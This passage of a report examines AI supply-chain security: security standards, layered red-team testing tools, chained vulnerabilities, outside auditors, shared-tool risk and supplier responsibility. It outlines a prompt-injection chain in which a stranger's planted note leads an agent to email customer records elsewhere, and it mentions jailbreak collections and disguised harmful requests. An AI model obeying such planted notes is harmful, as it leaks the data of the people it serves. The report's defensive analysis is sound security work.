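| Leave no layer above 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 0 |

Under each rule, the company buys six controls and could pass an inspection, but the attacker gives up only under the rule that sets a level for all layers.

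RAND's definition works like that rule, because a company can't claim to stop criminal gangs if its help desk would give one a password, even if its servers are well secured. ETSI's baseline is closer to the rule of two controls per layer, since it requires work on many layers but doesn't require them to be equally hard to attack. NIST's framework lets an organisation set its own target for each result, so it would permit any of the three splits.

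However, a rule based on an attacker's chance of success is the hardest to check, because an inspector can count controls but has to estimate how often a stranger could fool the help desk. RAND also suggests specific measures for each level, and a company could treat those as a checklist without asking whether they would stop the attacker.

A standard for one company also can't guarantee the security of layers that other companies own. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require developers, companies that host models, businesses that offer models to the public, and users to secure the systems they control. That would extend the duty to most of the stack, but each owner would still be responsible only for its own part. Customers had approved the stolen Drift tokens, Salesloft stored them and Salesforce accepted them, so the tokens didn't fall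 within any one owner's part.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Three companies can agree faster than a whole industry, but they would be writing rules for themselves. If they invited only other model developers, they would also lack people who know how cloud providers and software registries fail.

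### Testing several layers together

A red team attacks a system, with the owner's permission, to find its weaknesses. Yang and colleagues built AI-Infra-Guard, a free set of red-teaming tools, around the idea that each layer needs a different kind of test.

| Layer | How the tools test it | What shows a weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Compare programs with more than 1,400 rules | A known flaw or an open door |
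| Protocols and tools | A language model reads code and tool descriptions | A flaw in the program's logic |
| Agent behaviour | A language model talks to the agent | A planted secret in the agent's reply |
| Model | Disguise harmful requests in at least 26 ways | The share of requests that succeed |

Conventional scanners can miss new AI software because their databases may not include it. They may also misread version labels such as "b7824" and be unable to tell whether a flaw affects that version. They search mainly for the usual website flaws, whereas a common problem with AI software is that anyone can use it without a password.

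Even a tester who runs all four tests still needs to check whether their results combine. Suppose the infrastructure test finds a settings page that exposes a key, but the key can only add entries to a database of notes. The agent test finds that the agent, whose job includes emailing customer records to staff, trusts those notes. Separate reports on each layer might rate both problems as minor, but together they could let a stranger write a note that makes the agent send the records elsewhere.

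The number of possible combinations grows quickly. If each of four layers has ten weaknesses, a tester who treats them separately has 40 to examine, but there are 600 pairs that join two different layers and 10,000 chains that use one weakness from each. Nobody can try them all by hand, so a sensible red team would start with something valuable, such as customer records, and work backwards. Banerjee and colleagues' system is an attempt to automate the search for chains of flaws by using a language model.

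The best measurement of what combined tests add comes from within one layer. McKenzie and colleagues attacked each safeguard in turn, and this usually worked after conventional attacks had failed. There are fewer measurements of attacks that cross from software or hardware into the model, and Banerjee and colleagues calculated the success rate of their main attack chain rather than measuring it.

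A company can test its own agent by talking to it, but it can't attack its cloud provider's memory chips or take over a supplier's release system without permission. A red team therefore often has to stop at systems the company doesn't own, while a real attacker can continue. The owners could agree on a joint test, or the company could give the red team a working credential from each supplier to see what a thief could do with it. Using the credential would show the damage a supplier's failure could cause without anyone having to break into the supplier.

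### Outside auditors

On 3 December 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines follow from a voluntary accord that companies signed with President Trump in September.

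Although the accord focuses on AI developers, the six companies also cover other layers. Nvidia designs most of the chips, and Google runs a cloud and makes both chips and models. But the six exclude Amazon and Microsoft, which rent computing power to much of the industry, and the small suppliers whose failures caused trouble in 2026. It is also unclear how closely the auditors will examine security, because their deadline comes a month before the one for the standards. An auditor who examines only whether a model is safe to release might not check who can change the software that runs it.

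Illinois has gone further by requiring large developers of advanced models to have an independent audit every year from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A similar law in California already makes large developers publish how they protect unreleased model weights. To test such protections properly, an auditor would have to examine several layers, because a thief could reach the weights through a server, an employee or a supplier. However, the Illinois duty falls on the developer, so the auditor would depend on the developer's contracts for access to a cloud provider or a software company.

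Neither programme has measured results yet because it is too early, but the second LiteLLM compromise suggests one limit on what they can achieve. LiteLLM relaxed its approval rule for releases in the same week that the attacker used the release system. An auditor visiting a month earlier would have found the stricter rule, and the next yearly audit might have come long after the attack. If an administrator can switch off a control in a minute, an automatic alert to somebody outside the company would be more useful than an annual report.

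### Shared failures and paperwork

Coordination can make failures larger, because when defenders share a tool, its failure can affect all of them at once. Many projects had good reasons for choosing Trivy, the security scanner that exposed LiteLLM's passwords.

Suppose 100 companies each use a different scanner, and each scanner has a 5% chance of being compromised in a given year. On average, five companies are affected each year, and the chance that all 100 are is practically zero. If they all switch to the same better scanner, with a 1% chance, the average falls to one company a year. But a compromise of that scanner affects all 100 at once, and they then compete for the same few specialists to clean up. The shared scanner is also a more attractive target because one successful attack reaches 100 companies, so its chance of compromise may rise above 1%.

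Shared intelligence creates a similar target. The Forum's collections of jailbreaks would be valuable to anyone who stole them. A distiller that got hold of a shared list of suspicious accounts would know which ones to abandon. Limiting the list to a few trusted companies makes a leak less likely but keeps out the resellers and start-ups that could add missing information.

If the three-layer company spends two of its six budget units proving that it follows a standard, it has four left for protection. Even if it spends those four in the best way, an attacker has a 35% chance of success whether they go through software or people, and the expected loss is 35 instead of zero. Proving compliance would still be worthwhile if the company would otherwise have spent all six units on software, with an expected loss of 40.

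A checklist audit can also give false assurance. Shortly before the October attack, LiteLLM could have shown an inspector short-lived publishing tokens, signed releases and a rule that two people must approve each release. These were real improvements, but an inspector who checked them one by one would have missed the owner's token, which could override the approval rules.

The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less if telling each other about a problem means they must also report it to a regulator. Its members have an interest in light regulation, but the warning is plausible because a company's lawyers would want to review any message that could start an official investigation. The Forum also says that a broad definition of a reportable incident could make serious cases hard to find among trivial ones. A regulator could avoid part of the problem by requiring reports of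 serious thefts and letting companies share near misses voluntarily.

### Who should be responsible

When several companies share a defence, each may assume that another is looking after the weak point, and many don't know enough about their suppliers to check. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), by the British innovation company Plexal and GCSCC, a research centre at Oxford University, reports a survey of 18 people at 13 organisations. Of those people, 78% said their organisation had only limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain. The survey shows that the problem exists, but the sample is too small to show how common it is.

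A much larger survey, reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), asked 272 experts in late 2025 who should deal with the risks of AI. It used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then change their answers. The experts gave the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They judged users and the public to be the most vulnerable. The survey covered 24 risks, from false information to weapons, so it is only a rough guide to who should protect each layer of an AI system.

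Saeri and colleagues distinguish three parts of responsibility: who can reduce a risk, who ought to, and whose failure to act would let the harm happen. Each part can fall to a different company. For example, LiteLLM could have cancelled the key it leaked in May, and its failure to do so let the attacker in. Model developers could not have cancelled the key, but they could have capped how much a thief could spend with the credentials that the malicious release stole. Customers could have waited three days before installing a new release. A law that made developers like OpenAI and Anthropic responsible for the whole stack would put the duty on companies that could limit the damage but not prevent the break-in.

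Large developers have some power over other layers because they can choose their suppliers. A contract could require a supplier to cancel a leaked credential within an hour, name the person who cancels it, and have someone else confirm, by trying it, that the old credential no longer works.
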